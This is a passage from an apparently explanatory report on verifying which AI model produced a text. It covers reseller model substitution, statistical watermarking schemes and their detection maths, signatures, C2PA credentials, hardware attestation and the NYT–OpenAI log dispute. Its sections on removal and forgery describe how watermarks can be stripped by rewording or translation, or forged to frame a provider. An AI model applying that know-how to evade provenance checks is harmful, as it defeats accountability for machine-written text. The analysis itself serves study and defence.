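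Stronger signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official services are unavailable. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 academic papers. The team tested three of them with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. It matched 11 of the 24 advertised models to a different model. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

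In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so a flag is about 32 times as likely for a substituted model as for an honest service (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.03). But those trials included only three kinds of substitution. And in four of the 11 mismatches, the apparent model was newer or more expensive than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to do this, so some of the mismatches may be LLMmap's errors or careless routing by the reseller.

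All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. A reseller can also change the model after it has been tested.

### The Reflection 70B dispute

On September 5, 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer released Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on synthetic data from Glaive AI. According to OODA Loop (2024), it fell short of his claims in all later independent tests.

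People could download the weights and test them, or use a privately hosted version. Some users came to suspect that the hosted version was a different model, and its answers sometimes referred to Claude. In gileneo's thread *Report* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one commenter alleged that the private service was passing requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, citing these answers, a leaked system message and the way the service divided text into tokens.

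The last of these could be the best evidence. A Llama model that had picked up Claude's name in training would still use Llama's vocabulary of tokens. Different developers' models can divide the same text into different tokens, so a ten-token limit can cut off the same sentence at different points. A service that relayed Claude's answers would tend to cut them off where Claude does. But the thread contains only a commenter's summary of this evidence, not the measurements.

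Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive AI, at first called the references to Claude a mystery and admitted that he had not been able to reproduce the benchmark scores, VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reported. In a later post-mortem, he said that some of the strange behavior was reproducible but denied that the service had ever used Claude. He also said that the service had run on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*.

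Re-running the published weights could test Shumer's claims about those weights, but only Glaive's server records could have shown what was running on its servers that week.

### When the model has changed or gone

All these tests need the model that supposedly wrote the text. Developers regularly withdraw old models, and an outside examiner then has only the samples people saved, just as a handwriting examiner has only the letters a dead suspect left. The developer may still have the weights, but a faithful replay also needs the old software. Karvonen and colleagues replayed text from Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different program from the one that had generated it, and 5% of the tokens did not match even though the weights were the same. Open-weight models are easier to preserve, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

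A model can also change while its name stays the same. A buyer can check for this by saving answers to a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with new ones later, since Gao and colleagues' test works just as well on one service at two dates. But a mismatch would not show which set of answers came from the advertised model.

Temporary faults are worse for an examiner, because a genuine text may look impossible once the fault is fixed. In 2025 a bug in Anthropic's software went unnoticed for weeks. It sometimes stopped Claude from choosing the most probable token, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. If Anthropic had later replayed one of those answers on the repaired system, the stray characters would have counted heavily against a text that Claude had written.

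Anthropic had trouble reconstructing what had happened even at the time. In September, Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations. A developer may therefore have the weights, software and skill to replay a disputed answer but lack access to the prompt that produced it.

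## Can a statistical watermark take the place of the paper?

Replaying a conversation requires the prompt, the settings and the seed, and often nobody has kept them. Some providers now add a statistical watermark, a pattern in the choice of tokens, to the text their models generate, in case its origin is later disputed. An examiner can look for the watermark using only the text and the provider's secret key, without running the model.

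The name comes from papermaking, but a statistical watermark is in the words rather than the paper. The "1834" in the supposed Byron manuscript was part of the sheet, and anyone could read it by holding the page up to the light. If somebody had copied the poem onto fresh paper, the copy would not have had the date. Readers can't see a statistical watermark, but copying the text copies the watermark too. It survives screenshots and retyping, which destroy leftover codes and hidden characters.

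### Red and green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early scheme that researchers still use as a reference point. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, by a rule that the provider can keep secret.
2. With that generator, it sorts the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
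3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The lists change with the previous token, so no word is always green. Suppose that δ is 2 and the text so far is "The violin was made in", where the model gives "Italy" a probability of 20%. If "Italy" is green and, to keep the sum simple, every other token is red, the probability of "Italy" rises to

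0.20 × e² / (0.20 × e² + 0.80) ≈ 0.65

The detector later works out the same lists and counts the green tokens. A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance allows. The z-score measures how far the count is above that level:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the formula is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

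In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would give 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would have that many green tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted any z above 4 as a detection, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed by chance. They tested a small model with half of the vocabulary green. Its watermarked 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of these texts.

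A z-score is not a likelihood ratio, because it depends only on how unmarked text behaves. To get a ratio, the examiner also has to know how often the marked model picks green tokens. If that is 45% of the time, and the tokens are independent, the ratio for 90 green tokens out of 200 is

(0.45 / 0.25)^90 × (0.55 / 0.75)^110 ≈ 140 million

in favor of the marked model over a writer who didn't know the lists.

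Repetition can produce false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human biography that uses the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Google's tournament

Adding δ changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, can avoid this by changing only where the randomness comes from. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a small tournament.

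The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to make a seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher first score wins each pair, and ties are settled at random. The second scores decide the next round, the third scores decide the final, and the winner becomes the next token.

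In the violin sentence, the eight candidates might be "Cremona" four times, "Italy" twice, and "the" and "Venice" once each. If "Italy" has three 1s and the others have only 0s, "Italy" will win. With a different seed, "Cremona" might score higher. Averaged over all seeds, each token's chance of winning is exactly its probability under the model. A bizarre word will hardly ever win because it is rarely among the candidates.

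The detector checks a text by averaging the scores of the text's tokens. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. The researchers generally used thirty rounds instead of three, which gives the detector more evidence from each token.

Google tried the method on nearly 20 million live responses from its chatbot Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked responses. The test measured quality, not how reliably Google could recognize the responses afterward. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that Google ran the test itself and reported only aggregate results. In their own tests of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, the watermark changed the writing no more than a new random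 seed did, which supports the claim about quality, at least for prose.

Gemini's text has carried the SynthID-Text watermark since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for new Claude models in August 2026, and by early December Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, including older ones such as Opus 4.5. OpenAI announced its own watermark in October. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that it would begin with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API can choose whether to turn it on.

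These starting dates are useful in themselves. A text with a genuine Claude watermark cannot be from 2025.

### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

If a marked model picks green tokens at a steady rate q, the expected z-score is

z = (q − γ) × √T / √(γ(1 − γ))

The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score requires a text four times as long. With q at 0.45 and γ at 0.25, the expected score is 2.3 for 25 tokens and 6.5 for 200. The expected score reaches the threshold of 4 at 75 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

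In predictable text, q is closer to γ. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and adding 2 to the scores of all the green alternatives would still leave them with a combined probability below 1%. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. If such passages bring q down to 0.30, an average text needs 1,200 tokens to reach the threshold.

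Nemecek and colleagues measured both effects with SynthID-Text, setting the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

This problem may grow as models improve, because they tend to become more certain of the next token, as Dathathri and colleagues note. A provider may also weaken the mark on purpose to keep answers varied, since using one key replaces some of the randomness and makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyzes OpenAI's scheme, which limits the key's influence to a set share of the available randomness. This keeps more of the randomness at each step but leaves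 a weaker signal to detect.

OpenAI's detector still catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). That doesn't show that OpenAI's watermark is stronger than Google's, because the 39% figure comes from different models and texts.

### Can a key identify a version or a user?

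Anthropic says its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. A match is therefore evidence that the text came from Anthropic's models, but not that it came from Opus 5.5 or a particular conversation. If the bank's chat runs Claude, a match wouldn't settle the refund dispute, because text from any other Claude conversation would carry the same mark.

A provider could get a narrower answer by giving each version, or each customer, a separate key and then testing a disputed text with every key to see which matched. Nemecek and colleagues also describe "multi-bit" schemes, whose mark carries a short message such as a version number or an account number.

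More keys mean more chances of a false match. If a provider has a million customers with a key each and uses the threshold of 4, a disputed text will match about 30 customers by chance. Raising the threshold to 5.6 cuts the expected number of false matches to about 0.01. In the example where q is 0.45, an average text reaches that threshold at about 150 tokens instead of 75, so identifying one user in a million would need only about twice as much text as identifying the provider.

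Because a provider could easily make its watermark identify users, their main protection is the provider's choice not to. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a person, an organization or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues think that this claim is consistent with the published method, but that no outside experiment could confirm it. Only an audit of how the company assigns its keys could confirm it, and no auditor has access.

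### Removal

Someone who wants to deny that a real output came from the system, such as the student with the disputed essay, may try to remove the watermark, but light editing usually isn't enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the worst case for a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, with half of the vocabulary on the green list. Even if an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3.

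Real texts start with a weaker mark, and they are often shorter. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words. An edit can do so much damage partly because it also affects the tokens after it. In SynthID-Text, each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it, so a token keeps its original scores only if none of the five has changed. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75^5 of all the tokens, or about 24%, still count as evidence.

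Nemecek and colleagues report that rewording a text with another model greatly weakens these marks and that translating it removes them. They also cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't lower the text's quality. A given removal tool may still not work. One on the software site GitHub collected more than ten thousand endorsements within a week of Anthropic's announcement, though nobody had published evidence that it was effective.

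Anthropic replies that once somebody has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrites the essay by hand, but not if they have a second chatbot do it.

### Forgery

Removing the watermark from a real output leaves the examiner with little evidence either way, so the examiner cannot prove that the system wrote the text. A forged watermark is worse for authentication because it gives the examiner strong evidence that the system wrote a text it didn't write.

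The simplest false attribution starts with a text that carries a genuine watermark. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, warns that third parties can edit such a text without removing the mark and so attribute harmful content to the provider. If someone makes a harmless reply offensive by changing a few words, most of the tokens still come from the model, so the detector still finds the watermark.

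An outsider might also learn enough about a provider's pattern to put it into entirely new text. This is known as watermark stealing, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites earlier research on it.

The z-score doesn't protect against either. It measures how unlikely the pattern is to arise by chance, but the strength of the evidence here, as with leftover codes, depends on how often forgers add the pattern. If 1 in 20 people who want to blame Claude for an offensive paragraph can give it a convincing mark, the likelihood ratio in favor of Claude is at most 1 / 0.05, or 20, whether the z-score is 6.5 or 60.

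Forgery also weakens genuine watermarks as evidence, because a provider whose model did write a text can claim that someone faked the mark. Removing the mark from one text doesn't weaken the evidence from marks in other texts.

A watermark can mislead even when nobody has forged it. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in a fully marked text, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only proofreads an essay, the text may contain too few of its choices for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic accepts that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Desyatirikov also cites work in which a model learned a watermark's signature through distillation, so a distilled model might carry a trace of the original model's watermark as well as its style.

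### Can a watermark resist both?

Puccetti finds a trade-off between preventing removal and preventing misuse. A mark that survives editing also survives a forger's changes to the text, while one that breaks at the slightest change is hard to misuse but easy to remove. No single method he reviewed meets all the EU's requirements.

One option is to combine a watermark with signed metadata, a digital signature attached to the file. The watermark would survive copying, and nobody could forge the signature. But an attacker can still delete the metadata, edit the text and present it with only the watermark, so the combination helps most when a missing signature is suspicious.

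Other researchers have tried to make the watermark unforgeable. After the EU's draft code of practice appeared in December 2025, Li Chen and Kim set out to design a mark with explicit error rates that nobody could forge without a secret key. Nemecek and colleagues describe publicly checkable schemes, in which a provider makes the mark with a secret key and anyone can check for it with a public one. With red and green lists, by contrast, anyone who can check for the mark also knows which tokens to choose to forge it.

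A public check would help people whom a detector has wrongly accused. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organizations can apply to use it, so a school could test an essay while its author could not. Opening the detector to everyone would be fairer, but it would also let people who want to forge or remove a watermark test their work until it succeeded. A public key has the same drawback.

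Even the presence of a watermark is hard to confirm without the key. Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, to copy a phrase containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. If a key influences the choice, the fruit the model picks most often should change with the digits just before the choice. Ten early versions of the test showed no such effect. In a redesigned version, the digits could shift Fable's preference by 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked.

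That looked like a watermark, but an unmarked model from another developer showed a shift of 59 points in a similar test. Fable had also refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, which broke the study's rules. When Anthropic later marked the two other Claude models, one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, though Desyatirikov still counts the planned test as inconclusive.

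An examiner therefore has to trust the provider's detector. Public detectors tend to report a verdict without the score behind it, so the examiner cannot tell a text just above the threshold from one far above it.

If several providers could have produced a text, the examiner has to ask each one separately, because they use different keys and methods and have no shared detector. Puccetti proposes a central service that would forward a text to every participating provider. Such a service would need strict thresholds. If twenty providers each had a false alarm rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would set off at least one detector about 18% of the time.

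### When there is no mark

The two ratios for a watermark test are very unequal. The table assumes a false alarm rate of 1% throughout and compares a marked model with an unmarked source:

| Text tested | Marked texts caught | Ratio if the mark is found | Ratio if it is not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens of prose | 39% | 39 | 0.62 |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% | 56–59 | 0.41–0.44 |
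| OpenAI's watermark, 200 tokens | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI's watermark, a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

In the last row, someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the text came from OpenAI's model should lower that to about 46% if the detector finds nothing.

These ratios also assume that the model was adding the mark. Desyatirikov notes that Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as unmarked on September 23 and as marked by November 8, so the same model has produced both marked and unmarked text. For Haiku 4.5 and five other older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings. A company using OpenAI's models may have left the watermark off.

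Red-green lists and SynthID-Text add the mark through the software that draws the tokens, not through the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model like Kimi K3 can therefore run it with other software and get unmarked text without having to remove anything. Puccetti suggests building the mark into the model itself, but notes that people can train open-weight models further, which might weaken it. So a missing mark is not evidence that a person wrote the text, or even that no major developer's model did.

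A missing watermark can be strong evidence when there are many long, unedited texts to test. For example, a buyer who suspects that a reseller has swapped Claude for a cheaper model can collect a hundred such replies. If the advertised model marks all its prose and Anthropic's detector finds no watermark in any of them, the reseller is probably not supplying that model. A missing watermark in the student's essay means very little, because the essay is a single text that someone may have edited.

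### What the law required in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and since December 2 it has also applied to systems that were already on the market (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

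The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) lists two exemptions: systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's input, and systems authorized by law to detect or prevent crime. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that very short text is also exempt. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with one another as far as technically feasible, but the EU was still drafting the common technical standards when the December deadline passed.

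A voluntary code of practice tells providers how to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by August, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Signatories get more predictable enforcement because regulators will concentrate on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

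Article 50 requires only that people can detect a text as artificial, so it does not oblige a provider to reveal which model wrote it. Puccetti regards marks that carry longer messages as outside the article's scope. Readers may not see a notice either, because publishers' separate duty to disclose AI-generated text generally covers only text published to inform the public on certain topics of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The duty does not apply if a person with legal responsibility for the publication has properly reviewed the text.

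China relies more on labels that people can see. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers must put a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of generated text, or show a clear sign in the chat window. They must also put their name or code and a reference number in the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so text copied from a file or a chat window may have no label. A provider can supply text without the visible notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling it, but must then keep a log for at least six months of who received the text.

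## Can records and signatures prove where a text came from?

Rewording an essay can remove its watermark, but it doesn't change the provider's copy of the conversation in which a chatbot wrote it. That copy is a form of provenance. Provenance is weakened less than other kinds of evidence when a document has no paper, because provenance records, such as a sales receipt for a painting, have always been separate from the object itself.

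A record's reliability depends on the people who made and kept it. Stern's account of the diaries began with a real plane crash, but for the decades that followed, the magazine had only Heidemann's word. With a chatbot's text, an examiner also has to ask who could have faked each record and what it would leave unproven even if it were genuine.

| Record | Who could fake it | What a genuine one shows | What it leaves open |
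|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone | The words on a screen | Whether the service sent them |
| Shared link | The provider, or someone with a lookalike site | The service gave this reply | Hidden instructions and discarded replies |
| Exported chat | Anyone who has had the file | The messages saved in an account | Who was using the account |
| Provider's log | The provider, or an intruder | The conversation took place | Who was using the account |
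| Output store | The provider, or a user who plants an entry | The service produced very similar text | Who composed it |
| Digital signature | Anyone with the secret key | The key's holder signed exactly this record | Anything outside the record |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, or someone who breaks its protection | Certain software and weights ran on the chip | What the user asked for |

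### Screenshots, shared links and exports

Web browsers include tools that let users change the words on any page they open. The customer in the refund dispute could open the bank's real chat, type a promise over the real reply and take a screenshot. Checking the screenshot for signs of editing would not help, because the customer would have changed the text before taking it. Since a dishonest customer can produce such a screenshot as easily as an honest one, the screenshot's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The screenshot can still help the bank find the right conversation in its log.

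Some chatbots let a user publish a conversation at an address on the provider's site. A forger would have to break into that site or build a copy at a similar address, so a genuine link is good evidence that the service gave the reply. It is much weaker evidence of how the service usually behaves. If 1% of the replies to a prompt are offensive, a user who tries it fifty times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one, and can share that reply without the others. The shared page may also omit instructions that the user saved in the account's settings.

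An exported chat is a file of messages, usually with times and sometimes with the model's name. Users can change any of this in a text editor. But if the file also includes an ID number for each conversation, the provider can look up the conversation in its log. An invented conversation will have no entry, and an altered one will have an entry with different words. The provider can also send the export directly to a neutral expert, so the user can't edit it first.

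All these checks depend on the provider's log. In the refund dispute, the bank and the company that supplies the model may each have a log. If the two match, a forger would have had to change both. A log that includes the seed and settings would also let an examiner replay the conversation. Even a perfect log identifies an account and not a person, because people share passwords and leave computers unlocked.

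### A searchable store of past outputs

Looking up a conversation requires an account or an approximate date. A student who denies using a chatbot will supply neither, so the school needs to search by content. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that providers keep every output and let people check whether a questioned document resembles any of them.

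In one version, the software turns each stored output into a list of numbers, y_i, that represents its meaning. It does the same to the questioned document, y′, and finds the closest entry:

score = max_i (y′ · y_i) / (|y′| |y_i|)

An exact copy scores 1, and the score falls as the meanings diverge. A text that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match. A simpler search for shared words worked better in the researchers' tests.

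A word search of stored outputs detected reworded text much better than a watermark did. When another model heavily reworded 300-token answers by the small model GPT-2 XL, detection of a red-green watermark fell from 100% to 55.8%, while the word search still found 97.8% of the reworded answers. Both detectors were set to flag 1% of human texts. With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97.3% of reworded passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, which gives likelihood ratios of about 97 and 80.

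These ratios would probably be lower for a popular chatbot. Increasing the store from one million outputs to 15 million reduced detection of the Wikipedia passages from 90.0% to 80.4%, because a larger store contains more accidental matches for human texts. ChatGPT has produced tens of billions of conversations. The search also found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when given only about their first 20 words. A student could also reword the essay repeatedly. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that five rounds of rewording can cut detection by 75%.

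A match also doesn't show that the model composed the text. A student who asks a chatbot to proofread an essay puts a nearly identical copy into the store. Someone who wants to blame a model for an offensive paragraph can tell it to repeat the paragraph word for word, then invite others to search the store for it. An examiner could detect both cases from the prompt, and so needs the whole conversation, not only the matching output.

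Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take only 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. Privacy is a harder problem. Even if a service for checking texts against the stored outputs returned only "match" or "no match", an employer could enter a guess at an employee's resignation letter and learn whether somebody had drafted one like it. And nobody can keep a complete store for an open-weight model, because people run it on their own computers.

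### Signing each output

A digital signature gives a user evidence that others can check without searching anyone's log. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a card fee, and it replies, "The fee is not refundable." The provider's software puts the prompt, the reply, the model version and the time into one record.

It then runs the record through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. A tiny change in the text gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba in base 16, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

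Finally, the provider signs the hash. RSA, a common method, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, the secret key 7, and the record's hash 5. The provider raises the hash to the power 7 and divides by 33:

5^7 = 78,125 = 33 × 2,367 + 14

The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the power 3 and divide by 33:

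14^3 = 2,744 = 33 × 83 + 5

The remainder is 5, which matches the hash. Suppose the customer then changes one character, so that the fee is "now refundable" instead of "not refundable". The altered record has a different hash, say 8. The old signature still gives 5, so the check fails. To pass the check, the customer would need the signature 2, because 2^3 is 8. Anyone could find that by trial and error with numbers this small, but real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits, and there is no known practical way to find the right signature without the secret key.

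A valid signature can still mislead if the record leaves something out. If the provider signs the reply but not the prompt, the customer can ask for an example of a false promise that a bank might make, then present the answer as a real promise. Signing the reply and only the latest prompt isn't enough either, since the customer may have used an earlier message to ask for a false answer to the next question. The record has to cover the whole conversation, including the system prompt. An operator who wants to keep the system prompt secret can put only its hash in the record and, if a dispute arises, show the prompt to a court, which can check that it matches the hash.

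Signatures also break easily. If a word processor turns a straight apostrophe into a curly one, the hash changes, so a failed check can have an innocent cause. A person who quotes two sentences from a signed reply has to produce the whole record before anyone can verify the quote.

An unsigned text may still have come from the model, because anyone can copy the words without the signature. Suppose a provider signs every reply, but 95% of people who paste one into an essay drop the signature. Human writing never carries the signature, so the likelihood ratio for a missing signature, model to human, is 0.95, and a school checking the essay would learn almost nothing from its absence.

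The provider can sign a text that its model never wrote, or put a false time in the record. An independent time-stamping service can prevent backdating by signing the record's hash together with the current time. This proves that the record existed by then, so it gives a latest possible date, unlike the groundwood in the violin label, which gave an earliest one.

### Credentials in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records, which are best known for their use in photographs and video. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software collects statements about a file's origin, called assertions, into a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

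A photo file has room for a manifest, but plain text is only a sequence of characters. Earlier C2PA guidance treated text as unable to hold a manifest and suggested storing it separately, but the standard now includes a way to hide it in the text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, describes the method. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a visible character, such as a plain heart and a colored one. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the manifest as one invisible character.

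These characters can survive copying and pasting, but they are as easy to lose as the hidden characters in ChatGPT's output. They can also greatly lengthen a short text. A 5,000-byte manifest would add at least 5,000 characters to a one-line reply.

Constable and Hadley conclude that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. The committee had already objected to a simpler proposal for marking AI text with control characters, partly because such characters can interfere with searching. Constable and Hadley also reported in January 2026 that Microsoft, at least, would argue for leaving plain text out of the EU's marking requirement.

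Version 2.4 of the standard defines three ways to attach a manifest to text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Software can put the manifest in invisible characters, in a visible block of code at the start of a structured file, or in the code of a web page. The last two suit a published article better than a pasted paragraph.

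Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adopted statistical watermarks for ordinary text, but as of December 2026 none of them appears to sign each chat reply, even though a standard exists. Their chatbot customers therefore can't get the kind of signed record in the bank example.

### Can hardware show which model ran?

A provider's signature doesn't prove that the model named in the record produced the reply. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and still sign a record that names Opus 5.5.

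Hardware attestation moves part of the trust from the seller to the chip's maker. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to change. When software and weights load into this area, the chip computes their hash and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The software then creates a new key inside the protected area to sign the model's outputs, and the chip's signature covers that key too. A buyer can then trace a reply to the software that signed it, and that software to the chip.

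This works best for an open-weight model, because anyone can hash the published weights and compare. It would catch quantization, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. If the weights are secret, the buyer has to trust the developer about which hash belongs to Opus 5.5, but could still check that the model hadn't changed since last month.

Attestation can also show that a model generated a text, while TOPLOC's fingerprints show only that the model processed it. This works because the protected software can be set to sign only the tokens it has just generated. Attestation needs little extra computing because the chip runs the model more or less normally, whereas the cryptographic proofs would take weeks. But someone who broke the chip's protection could sign anything, and attestation covers only replies that come with a signature.

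### The ChatGPT logs in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them. The case shows what can happen when one party has the only log. Nobody doubts that the outputs came from ChatGPT. The newspaper wants to know how often they reproduced its articles, and the main evidence is in OpenAI's records.

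OpenAI continued to delete some conversations after the suit began, including those that users had asked it to delete. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve them. OpenAI objected that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Three days later, Wang's *Order* (2025) described a hypothetical user who had found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete those chats.

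Her point was that deletions could bias a sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 chats reproduces an article, and that users delete 60% of those chats but only 10% of the others. A random sample of 20 million from all chats should contain about 2,000 that reproduce an article. A sample of the same size from the surviving chats would contain about 890, and a bigger one would have the same bias.

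In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, but later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. OpenAI (2025) argued in a November brief that, by the publishers' own account, at most 0.006% of the sample, or 1,200 conversations, could support their claim about copied articles. Wang rejected the proposal. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and found that she had weighed privacy adequately, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

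OpenAI's proposal would have let a defendant choose which evidence its opponents saw, though its privacy concern was serious. In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) quoted Wang's description of that concern as "sincere". Heidemann's wish to protect his informants also sounded humane, but it kept everyone else from checking his story. A court could order OpenAI to produce the logs, whereas Stern's managers had signed a contract that let Heidemann keep his source to himself.

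The dispute continued after OpenAI produced the logs. According to a July 2026 brief by the Times and the other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the first version of the sample had more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version five weeks later. The publishers also say that OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more outputs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected works, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

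The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. They say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying attached to the complaint. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Wang responded by asking both sides for a schedule of further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government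 included, against New York Times* (2026) describes the arguments.

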